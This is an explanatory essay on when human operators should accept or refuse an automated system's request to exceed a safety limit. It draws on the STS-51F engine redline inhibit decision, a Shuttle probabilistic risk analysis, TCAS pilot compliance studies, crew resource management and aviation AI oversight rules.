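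Even if the system in the illustration detected every real need, p would rise only to 9.1%. A stricter system that detected 80% of real needs but made a request in only 0.1% of other cases would raise p to 44%. It would also miss 20 real needs out of 100 instead of five, and designers of safety systems often accept false alarms to avoid such misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, suggests a limit to how many false alarms are acceptable. It cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person and an automated system together may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

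An operator can also raise p by checking a second instrument. In the illustration, the odds that the problem is real are 95 to 999 before this check. Suppose the second instrument shows a problem in 90% of real cases and 10% of false alarms. If it shows one, the odds are multiplied by nine, and p rises from 8.7% to 46%. This works only if the second instrument's errors are independent of the first system's.

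The same arithmetic applies to the phantom TCAS alerts near Washington. Suppose that one in four advisories to climb or descend is normally necessary, which makes the odds 1 to 3, and that interference makes false advisories 50 times as common. The odds fall to 1 to 150, so p is about 0.7%. A crew should still obey if a collision is more than 150 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre, as it surely is well above the ground.

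### The loss of an engine on STS-51F

In July 1985, a flight controller had to make this kind of judgement within seconds. The Space Shuttle's three main engines burned hydrogen and oxygen for more than eight minutes on the way to orbit. In each engine, a hot-gas turbine drove the high-pressure hydrogen pump. The engine could explode if the gas got too hot, so two sensors measured the gas temperature. Each engine's computer shut the engine down if the reading passed a redline. If one sensor gave an impossibly high reading, the computer disqualified it and relied on the other.

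In *Failure Control Techniques for the SSME*, a report by the shuttle engine's manufacturer, Taniguchi counted 27 major incidents in more than 1,200 test firings, even though automatic limits and people were monitoring the engines. Three of those tests destroyed the engine.

In the mirror case described earlier, the breach is running an engine past its redline. The breach is necessary if the engine is healthy, the reading is false and the vehicle needs the thrust.

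The timings below come from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), and the account of events comes from NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), a staff newspaper article. Times are counted from *Challenger*'s lift-off on July 29.

1. **2:00.** One of the centre engine's two temperature sensors begins to fail, and its reading starts to drift.
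2. **3:41.** The engine's other sensor fails, and the controller disqualifies it.
3. **5:43.** The first sensor's reading drifts past the redline but stays below 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 1,340°C), the level at which the controller would have rejected it. The controller shuts down a healthy engine. The Shuttle's computers automatically inhibit the redlines on the other two engines, to guard against losing another engine to bad sensors.
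4. **About 6:06.** The flight dynamics officer, Brian Perry, has chosen an "abort to orbit", which means continuing to a lower orbit than planned. The crew starts burning off more than 4,000 pounds of propellant to make the vehicle lighter.
5. **About 7:00.** *Challenger* can now reach a runway across the Atlantic on a single engine. Jenny Howard, the booster systems officer, has the redlines switched back on.
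6. **8:00 to 8:10.** *Challenger* passes the point after which it could lose a second engine, land across the Atlantic and still drop its external fuel tank safely.
7. **8:13.** One of engine 3's sensors drifts past the redline. About three seconds later, its reading becomes impossible.
8. **Seconds later.** Howard calls "limits to inhibit". The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, has the instruction relayed to the crew.
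9. **9:42.** The two remaining engines shut down as planned, with *Challenger* 110 feet per second short of its target speed. It reaches orbit and completes a mission of nearly eight days.

Howard's two decisions followed the same rule, though they look contradictory. At seven minutes, a false shutdown would have been a nuisance, because *Challenger* could land with one engine. The protection was therefore worth having, and she restored it. A little over a minute later, a false shutdown would have been much more harmful, and she had more reason to expect one.

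### What Howard knew

The engine controller compared the temperature readings with fixed limits. Howard could use at least three kinds of information that the controller's shutdown logic did not.

She could see all the engines. Three of the six temperature sensors had failed, and the remaining one on engine 3 seemed to behave like those on the centre engine. These sensors had also failed on earlier flights.

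Howard could compare the temperature with other measurements. If a pump had really been running hot, engineers would have expected an oxidiser valve to open further to give it more power, and the pump's discharge pressure to change. She said that the engines' other readings looked good. The controller also received the pressures, but did not use them when checking the temperature against its redline.

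She also knew where *Challenger* was in its ascent, and that a second engine shutdown at that point would leave it without a good option. The controller applied the same redline whether or not the Shuttle could land on one engine.

Only the second of these is direct evidence about whether engine 3 was healthy. The failed sensors on other engines made a false reading more likely, and the stage of the flight changed the consequences of acting on a false reading. In the rule's terms, Howard had a better estimate of p than the controller's logic could produce, and she could also weigh B.

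### Did the call save the Shuttle?

Tom Holloway, who headed NASA's flight director office, praised the call but thought it correct to say only that it may have saved the Shuttle. He told NASA's newspaper that it was "very difficult to know" whether the sensor would have shut down engine 3.

In a later NASA retrospective, *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights*, Owen states more confidently that inhibiting the protection prevented a premature shutdown of a second engine.

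The sensor data support Holloway. The staff newspaper described the remaining sensor's reading as a temperature excursion near the redline, but NASA's mission report, published a month later, states that it stayed within its limits. Both accounts can be true if the reading came close to the redline without crossing it. The controller would shut down an engine only if every sensor it had not rejected exceeded the limit, so on that evidence it would probably have left engine 3 running anyway.

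It is also unclear how bad a second shutdown would have been. Perry said *Challenger* always had an acceptable place to land, and that the problem was "where the tank would go". But a landing on one engine would have been a difficult emergency that no crew had flown, so his remark doesn't show that the risk to the crew was negligible.

None of this makes Howard's call wrong, because a precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. She had to decide from what she could see at eight minutes and a few seconds, when another sensor was apparently failing in a familiar way.

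### How often would a shutdown be false?

Two years later, Howell (1987), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle With and Without Fuel*, assessed whether the Shuttle was safer with or without the fuel turbine's temperature redline. Howell worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engines.

He began with the failure records, which showed that sensors of the older type had failed 26 times in about 265,000 seconds of use. In 22 of these failures, the sensor immediately gave an impossible reading, so the controller ignored it. In the other four, the sensor first gave a reading beyond the redline for long enough to signal a shutdown. In 687 engine firings, the fuel turbine had overheated five times in ways that NASA believed could also happen in flight.

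From these rates, Howell calculated the probability of 12 possible sequences of events during a 520-second firing. Five of them end with the controller shutting down the engine:

| State | What happens, in order | Shutdown | Probability per engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | The engine overheats while both sensors work | Correct | 0.010751 |
| S6 | The controller disqualifies one sensor, then the other falsely signals overheating | False | 0.000321 |
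| S7 | The controller disqualifies one sensor, then the engine really overheats | Correct | 0.000332 |
| S9 | One sensor falsely signals overheating, then the other does too | False | 0.000058 |
| S10 | One sensor falsely signals overheating, then the engine really overheats | Correct | 0.000060 |

The two false states add up to 0.000379 and all five to 0.011522, so about 3.3% of shutdowns would be false. With a newer type of sensor, about 0.5% would be.

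Howell found that the redline was well worth having. He estimated that without it, there was a 3.3% chance per flight that at least one of the three engines would overheat with nothing to shut it down. (This matches the share of false shutdowns only by coincidence.) With the redline and the older sensors, the chance of an undetected overheating fell to about 1 in 64,000, but the sensors added a chance of about 1 in 880 that the controller would shut down a healthy engine. If both errors are equally bad, the redline cuts the total risk by a factor of 29.

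Weighting the two errors equally is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Flying without the redline would be the better choice only if a false shutdown were more than about 29 times as harmful as an undetected overheating. That is hard to believe for a whole flight, because an overheating engine could destroy the Shuttle.

### After one sensor has failed

The picture changes once the controller has disqualified a sensor. Only S6 and S7 then lead to a shutdown. Howell didn't report how often such a shutdown would be false, but it follows from his table:

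0.000321 / (0.000321 + 0.000332) ≈ 49%

When both sensors work, a single bad reading can't stop the engine, but once one sensor has failed, a bad reading from the other can. Based on Howell's data, a lone sensor seems to give a false signal about as often as an engine overheats. A shutdown command that would normally be correct about 97% of the time is then correct only about half the time, and the break-even ratio falls from about 29 to about 1.03. With the newer sensors, about 27% of these commands would still be false by the same calculation.

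This also qualifies Owen's lesson from the flight that "instrumentation systems can be less reliable than your hardware". Howell's figures support that lesson for individual sensors, but they don't justify ignoring shutdown commands in general, because two unreliable sensors that must agree can make a fairly reliable alarm.

The 49% covers a whole firing of one engine, but Howard had 89 seconds left and a switch that inhibited the redlines on both remaining engines. At Howell's rates, engine 3's last sensor had about a 0.13% chance of giving a false signal in those 89 seconds. Each of the two engines had about a 0.11% chance of really overheating, or 0.21% together. On these averages, a shutdown in that period would have been false about 39% of the time, so inhibiting the redlines made sense if B was more than 1.6 times C.

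C is smaller here than it first seems. If an engine had really overheated with the redline on, the controller would have shut it down, and *Challenger* would have faced the same emergency on one engine. So C is only the extra harm of an explosion, multiplied by the chance that the hot engine would explode before the planned cutoff. NASA's *Booster Standard Console Procedures* (2005), a later manual for the flight controllers who monitored the engines, says each redline leaves some margin before catastrophic failure. The manual accepts using that margin when the alternative is losing the vehicle and crew.

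An explosion could still have killed the seven people on board, so the averages alone don't settle the matter. The case for Howard's call also depends on evidence that the averages leave out.

### Failures with a shared cause

There is good reason to doubt Howell's assumption that sensors fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, the manufacturer had been investigating the sensors since November 1983. Each contained a platinum wire so thin that it was barely visible. Engineers found that heating the sensor to 1,970°F to join its other parts weakened the wire, so sensors made this way shared the same defect.

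The flight itself also fits badly with the assumption that sensors fail independently. If they did, then at Howell's rates, which give each sensor about a 5% chance of failing during a full firing, three or more of the six would fail on only about one flight in 450. His model also gives only a 2% chance of any false shutdown in the Shuttle's first 19 flights, and STS-51F was the nineteenth. Chance could still explain the failures, and this flight was chosen for the calculations because it was unusual, but a shared defect is a simpler explanation.

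After three failures, Howard could reasonably treat the fourth sensor as much less reliable than average, even without knowing about the wire. If its chance of giving a false signal was ten times Howell's figure, about 86% of shutdowns in the last 89 seconds would have been false, and inhibiting the redlines would have been right even if C was six times B.

A shared cause can also mislead an operator. If the second instrument in the earlier illustration had only repeated the first one's data, p would have stayed at 8.7%, but the operator would have felt more certain.

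### Probabilities nobody knows

Howell had more data than most operators will ever have, but his key rate, how often the older sensors gave false signals, still came from four events. If the true rate lay anywhere in the usual 95% range for a count of four, the 49% could be anything from about 21% to 71%. The newer sensor had given no false signals, so he assumed that they made up the same share of its failures as of the older sensors' failures. He simulated 60 million engine firings, and the results closely matched his equations. But the simulation used the same rates and assumptions, so it tested only the algebra.

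An operator who doesn't know p can work out the break-even value and ask whether p is clearly above or below it. If B is a thousand times C, the decision is the same whether p is 5% or 50%. If B and C are close, as they may have been for Howard, the operator needs better evidence or should expect to be wrong fairly often.

NASA's later procedures gave controllers quick tests to replace some of the guesswork. By then the fuel turbine had four temperature sensors. If all the trusted sensors for a measurement moved in the same direction and at least one had passed the limit, controllers had to treat the engine as "suspect", because a real fault should affect all the sensors. They could not use vibration readings this way until NASA had approved those readings for automatic shutdowns. With an older vibration system, nobody could tell a broken sensor from a broken pump, so its readings would have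 done little to change the estimated probability of a real fault.

These tests separate cases where p is probably high from cases where it is probably low. That is often sufficient, even though the tests don't produce a value for p.

### Who bears the harm

B and C have to include harm to people who have no part in the decision. On STS-51F, a second engine shutdown might have caused the external tank to fall somewhere unsafe. The risk to people below was a reason to keep the engine running, even though the controller's logic did not account for it.

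More often, the effect on third parties is a reason to refuse. When planning software recommends landing with 50 minutes of reserve fuel instead of 60, the airline gains revenue from extra cargo, but the passengers bear most of the added risk. Other crews bear some of it too, because they may have to give way if the flight runs short and declares an emergency. Simply adding up gains and losses could favour the breach if the cargo is valuable enough.

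That seems wrong to many people, and the rule doesn't resolve the objection. Whenever the people at risk have not agreed to the exchange, a sensible precaution is to count only avoided danger in B, not money or convenience. The airline could still accept less reserve fuel to deliver a patient to hospital, but not to carry more freight.

### What can't be undone

An average counts a 1% chance of killing 300 people the same as three certain deaths. Some people reject that comparison and would give a catastrophe extra weight, which they can do by increasing B or C, whichever includes it. On STS-51F, both included one to some degree, since a false shutdown and an exploding engine could each have led to disaster. Howard therefore couldn't decide how to set the switch just by being cautious.

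Reversibility is a more practical guide. Once the controller shut down a main engine, the engine stayed off for the rest of the ascent, but the crew could move the limit switch back in a second. With the redlines inhibited, Howard could still change her mind if engine 3's other readings got worse, provided there was enough warning. Leaving the redlines on might have led to a shutdown she couldn't reverse.

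The rule also assumes that the operator must accept or refuse immediately. If there is time, a quick check can be better than either. Suppose B is eight times C in the earlier illustration. When p is 8.7%, the operator should refuse. If the second instrument also shows a problem, p rises to 46%, and the operator should accept. Without the check, the operator would have refused a request worth accepting. TCAS leaves no time for this, but a planning recommendation on the ground usually does.

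### The next request

The decision rule considers each request in isolation, which can make almost any small breach look reasonable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that landing with ten minutes less fuel adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. On one flight, that is hard to distinguish from zero. An airline that allows it on 500,000 flights a year should expect one extra fatal accident every 20 years.

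An operator can include this by adding a term for the effect on later decisions, D:

pB > (1 − p)C + D

D is hard to estimate, but it isn't always small. Each waiver NASA granted for the Shuttle's O-rings made the next one easier to grant. An operator who accepts several requests from the same software may also check the next one less carefully, as Captain Berg did, and so lose the ability to estimate p. D can be negative if refusing a good request would teach a crew to ignore the system.

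An exception sets a safer precedent if it comes with conditions for ending it. NASA's procedures list when the engine limits may be inhibited. In one case, which closely resembles STS-51F, an engine is out, a redline sensor has failed, and one more failure of the same type could wrongly shut down another engine. After an engine fails, controllers must recommend switching the limits back on as soon as possible or at a set point in the ascent, so the crew doesn't fly the rest of the way without protection just because nobody moved the switch.

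## Preparing operators to answer: training, procedures and displays

Three days before *Challenger* lost its centre engine on STS-51F and aborted to orbit, the mission control team practised the same engine failure and the same type of abort in a simulator. When the real engine shut down, the controllers analysed the problem, chose the abort and had the crew dumping propellant within 25 seconds, according to NASA's staff newspaper. Brian Perry, who chose the abort, said it "all seemed real familiar."

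It is hard to say how much this simulation helped, because Perry's team ran simulations regularly and no unrehearsed team faced the same failure. The newspaper describes the rehearsal as an engine failure and doesn't mention failing sensors, so the rehearsal is better evidence about Perry's decision than about Jenny Howard's call to inhibit the redlines.

Howard benefited from a prepared vocabulary. Her phrase "limits to inhibit" named a switch and its position, so nobody who relayed it had to ask what it meant.

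### Practising the collision warning

Airline pilots have even less time to answer a collision warning, and researchers have measured how training changes their response. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a simulator with a working TCAS and urged them to use their best judgement as a controller directed them through busy traffic towards Dallas-Fort Worth.

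On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. A pilot who strays from the required vertical speed for one second of a 30-second advisory has not complied fully, but has still complied for about 97% of the time.

Fleming and Pritchett (2015) say in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* that most training presents collision warnings as isolated events. Their programme used a simulator that linked the cockpit to air traffic control, so pilots could practise handling conflicting information from a controller and TCAS. They compared 18 pilots who had taken this training with 16 who had not.

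The trained pilots began complying sooner, and they complied more when the information conflicted, as it did at Überlingen. Across all the events, however, they did not spend a significantly larger share of the time complying, perhaps because most pilots already complied most of the time.

Training also reduced overreactions to TCAS, which have injured passengers and crew. In *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*, Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) found fewer aggressive responses among the trained pilots. But the trained and untrained groups flew in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the improvement.

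These pilots were learning to apply a rule that regulators had already set, so the results don't show that training would help a pilot tell a good request from a bad one when no rule covers the choice.

Most pilots get much less varied practice. In EUROCONTROL's pilot survey, 2,333 pilots had trained for an ordinary climb advisory, but only 930 had trained for a crossing climb, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. No pilot reported training for a reversed advisory.

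TCAS sometimes reverses an advisory during an encounter. *TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary of the same research, describes a case involving two Boeing 757s in November 2011. A Finnair crew kept descending despite an advisory to climb. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly followed its own advisory to descend, and TCAS then told it to climb instead. A pilot who has only practised simple advisories might mistake the reversal for a malfunction.

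Surprise during training may also help pilots follow advisories. Among pilots who described an advisory they had followed, 46% said their instructors warned them before a simulated one, compared with 58% of those who described an advisory they had not followed. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but airlines that simulate advisories without warning may also train their pilots better in other ways.

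### When the autopilot answers first

Pritchett and Fleming found that letting the autopilot fly the advisory increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs.

One likely reason is that pilots switch the function off when an instruction looks wrong, as a climb towards another aircraft's altitude does. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs in an earlier study. When they disconnected it, the advisory had usually been confusing and the controller had given a conflicting instruction. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) similarly reports that pilots disengaged the function in some of the situations where pilots flying by hand had historically failed to comply. Automatic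 response can therefore help when a pilot is slow to react, but it helps less when the pilot disagrees with the advisory.

The function also caused problems after the conflict was over. Pilots had difficulty remembering which autopilot modes they had been using, and the automatic manoeuvre had in effect erased the speed and altitude targets set by the controller. A crew that had correctly departed from its clearance could therefore fail to return to it. Training that ends when TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" does not cover this return.

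### Training pilots to look ahead

A pilot who has anticipated a problem has more time to judge a request about it. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) tested whether an hour of training could help pilots anticipate problems. The training taught them to keep asking what mattered most next, look for the relevant evidence and decide whether they needed to act.

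Nineteen first officers from a US airline monitored simulated descents before and after the training, while a pilot working with the researchers flew and made planned mistakes. Their average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of four. Thirteen improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. They did not resolve problems any faster.

In one of the planned mistakes, the pilot flying called for more flap while the aircraft was too fast. This closely resembles an automated system's request to exceed a limit, except that it came from a person. Above a certain speed, the force of the air can damage the flaps, so the monitoring pilot should have objected. Eight of the 19 pilots got the lowest score on this event, which meant clearly unacceptable performance. Each pilot faced the event only once, some before the training and some after it.

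The training seems to have helped mainly with the harder scenarios. On those, pilots averaged 2.51 before the training and 3.28 after it. On the easier ones, the averages were 3.17 and 3.19. Every pilot flew two simulator sessions, and no group flew both without training, so practice in the first session may explain some of the gain.

Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) then tried teaching similar skills online, which is cheaper for airlines (*Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*). Thirty-eight pilots took a multiple-choice test, completed a tutorial and took another version of the test at least two days later. Their average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and all but one improved.

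This trial had no control group either, and the researchers acknowledge that taking the first test might have taught the pilots something. They have not yet tested whether the gains carry over to a simulator. Choosing the right answer about a descent in a laptop test is much easier than noticing the same problem while talking to a controller and configuring the aircraft to land.

### Deciding in advance

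Operators can save time in an emergency by agreeing beforehand on the exceptions they will allow. A useful agreement specifies the limit, who may waive it and in what circumstances, what evidence that person must check, and when the limit applies again.

NASA's published console procedures for the Shuttle's engines, discussed in the previous section, are a good model. The table compares them with an invented airline rule for diverting with a seriously ill passenger aboard.

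| | Shuttle engine redlines | Company crosswind limit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit does | Shuts down an engine at a set reading | Forbids landing in a crosswind above 30 knots |
| When someone may waive it | One engine is out, a redline sensor has failed, and another such failure could wrongly stop a second engine | A passenger needs urgent treatment, and every airport within the limit is at least 20 minutes further away |
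| Who decides | The flight director, on the booster officer's recommendation | The captain, after asking the first officer for objections |
| Evidence to check | Which sensors have failed, and whether the trusted ones agree | The tower's latest wind and runway reports |
| How the limit returns | Controllers recommend switching it back on as soon as possible or at a set point in the ascent | The crew goes around if the crosswind passes 33 knots or the runway is wet, and the next flight uses 30 |

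The captain has to get the wind from the tower because the planning software that recommended the airport may have used an old report. The 33-knot ceiling is the value at which test pilots had demonstrated landings in the earlier example, so the airline can examine the evidence for it before anyone is under pressure.

A captain still has to apply the rule honestly, and an airline could write a rule that is too permissive. NASA's O-ring waivers also had procedures and signatures. An airline should therefore record and review each use of an exception, including those on flights that landed normally. Otherwise, managers may learn that a rule is badly written only after an accident, as they could with the unstable approaches in the go-around project.

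No list of exceptions will be complete. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. The pilot in command's emergency authority covers such situations, and written exceptions are meant to reduce how often a crew has to rely on it.

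The argument for these rules is strong, but it is based on experience and reasoning rather than experiments. NASA never flew comparable missions with and without the rules.

### Crew resource management with a machine

In 1978, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the people, equipment and information available to them. This includes teaching junior pilots to raise concerns and captains to listen to them.

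One CRM routine is to verbalise, verify and monitor. Suppose a flight management system proposes descending at 280 knots below 10,000 feet. The pilot flying says, "It's proposing 280, and the limit is 250." The other pilot checks both numbers, the pilots agree on an answer, and both watch what the aircraft does next. Saying the limit aloud makes it harder for the crew to approve the descent without noticing that it breaks a rule.

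*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposes extending CRM to automation. It recommends "working agreements" that specify who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own until it detects a hazard, then alert the pilot and wait for approval. An agreement could also set how large a benefit must be before the software proposes a change, so that pilots don't face a new route every time the wind shifts.

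They also want the pilot and the software to share information. A pilot may know which city has a suitable hospital for a sick passenger, while the software has only runway and weather data. The pilot should be able to enter that fact, or type in a different airport and see the predicted fuel, arrival time and risk. The software should display its reasons, its confidence and the other options it considered.

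Shively and colleagues did not measure how these design recommendations affect pilots' decisions. The comparison with a human colleague also has weaknesses. A first officer who suggests landing above a crosswind limit almost certainly knows that the limit exists, while planning software may contain no record of it. Neogi and colleagues, who favour research on human-machine teams, accept that findings about human teams won't transfer directly. The FAA also advises against personifying automation. Airlines can adopt the working agreements and two-way displays without teaching pilots to think of the software as a teammate.

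CRM's most useful contribution may be making checks compulsory. Neogi and colleagues describe a Penn State computer simulation of a drone delivery service with five aircraft making 60 flights in a day. One drone had a weakened battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. None of the monitoring arrangements caught the problem perfectly, and when the simulated operators were busy, they put off checks until it was too late. Real people might do better or worse, but the reason for the delay is familiar, since postponing other work causes problems immediately and skipping a check usually doesn't.

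### What a request should show

Pritchett and Fleming found that changing the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance with TCAS. *Improving pilot understanding of TCAS through the traffic situation display* (Cleveland, 2013), a thesis that Pritchett supervised, gives an idea of the changes the group was considering. They included lines marking the boundaries that TCAS uses and a prediction of the safe altitude during an advisory. Cleveland warned that some features could make confusing situations worse.

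Pilots may simply have too little time to study extra information during an advisory. A planning recommendation on the ground leaves much more. If software proposes landing with less reserve fuel than the airline requires, its display might read:

- **Limit:** 60 minutes of fuel at landing, set by the airline.
- **Purpose of the limit:** to cover delays and a late change of airport.
- **Predicted margin:** 50 minutes, which is 10 below the limit.
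- **Reason for the proposal:** room for two more tonnes of cargo.
- **Data used:** the 06:00 wind forecast. Excludes traffic delays and runway closures.
- **Uncertainty:** between 41 and 57 minutes on nine flights out of ten.

The line on excluded data could be the most valuable. A note like that might have reminded more pilots in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues to consider the other flights heading for Hanover. The range also matters, because a captain who would accept 50 minutes might refuse a plan that could easily leave 41. This format is only a suggestion, and an airline should test it with deliberately bad proposals before relying on it.

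Such tests matter because explanations can make people accept bad advice. In a 2021 paper, "Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?", Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of the person and the system. The participants were not pilots and had no operating limits to consider, but a pilot could make the same mistake by treating a fluent explanation as evidence that the recommendation is correct.

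Explanations are useful only if a pilot can check them. The explanation "Hanover is 12 minutes away, and traffic is not included" lets the pilot verify the time and ask the controller about traffic. "Landing at Hanover is the best option given current conditions" makes the recommendation sound better without giving the pilot anything to check.

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in "To Trust or to Think", also from 2021. With help from a simulated AI, 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, and participants who enjoy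 effortful thinking benefited most.

A diversion tool could apply this idea by showing the airports, weather and fuel first, and displaying its recommendation only after the pilot has picked an airport. If the two choices differ, the pilot has a specific disagreement to investigate. This would suit a diversion with an hour of fuel to spare, but during a fire or a collision warning the delay could kill people, so pilots have to do the independent thinking beforehand, in briefings and training.

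### What regulators ask for

EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Act's article on human oversight, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The proposal's subjects include transparency and human oversight, according to *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale.

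The drone news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on two levels of AI, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Level 1 AI assists people. Level 2 AI works with them as a team and, as EASA describes it, can make decisions automatically under human oversight. A later draft of EASA's technical guidance also explores Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

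Software that recommends landing with 50 minutes of fuel would probably count as Level 1, because the crew or dispatcher makes the decision. A system that starts an unusual descent unless the pilot objects looks more like Level 2. These levels describe how much authority the machine has, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular request is. A Level 1 tool can recommend breaking a protective limit, and a pilot with automation bias may approve it.

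US rules for airliners don't depend on whether a system uses AI. Neogi and colleagues explain that, under 14 CFR 25.1302, equipment installed for the crew must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Designers must also, as far as practicable, enable crews to manage foreseeable errors. An AI system whose recommendations change unpredictably would have difficulty meeting that standard. But the rule covers installed equipment, so planning software on a pilot's tablet may fall outside it. The rule also treats the aircraft as a tool used by a responsible pilot, which fits less well as machines take more decisions.

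Both approaches rely on people responding as designers expect. Boeing made that assumption about MCAS, and after the two 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the committees that write industry safety standards to give more attention to how crews react. Neogi and colleagues report that one group has begun drafting guidance, but the industry still has no well-established document on how to validate these assumptions. Many manufacturers test crews in simulators, but they have no agreed standard for how much evidence they need before relying on crews to refuse a bad request in time.
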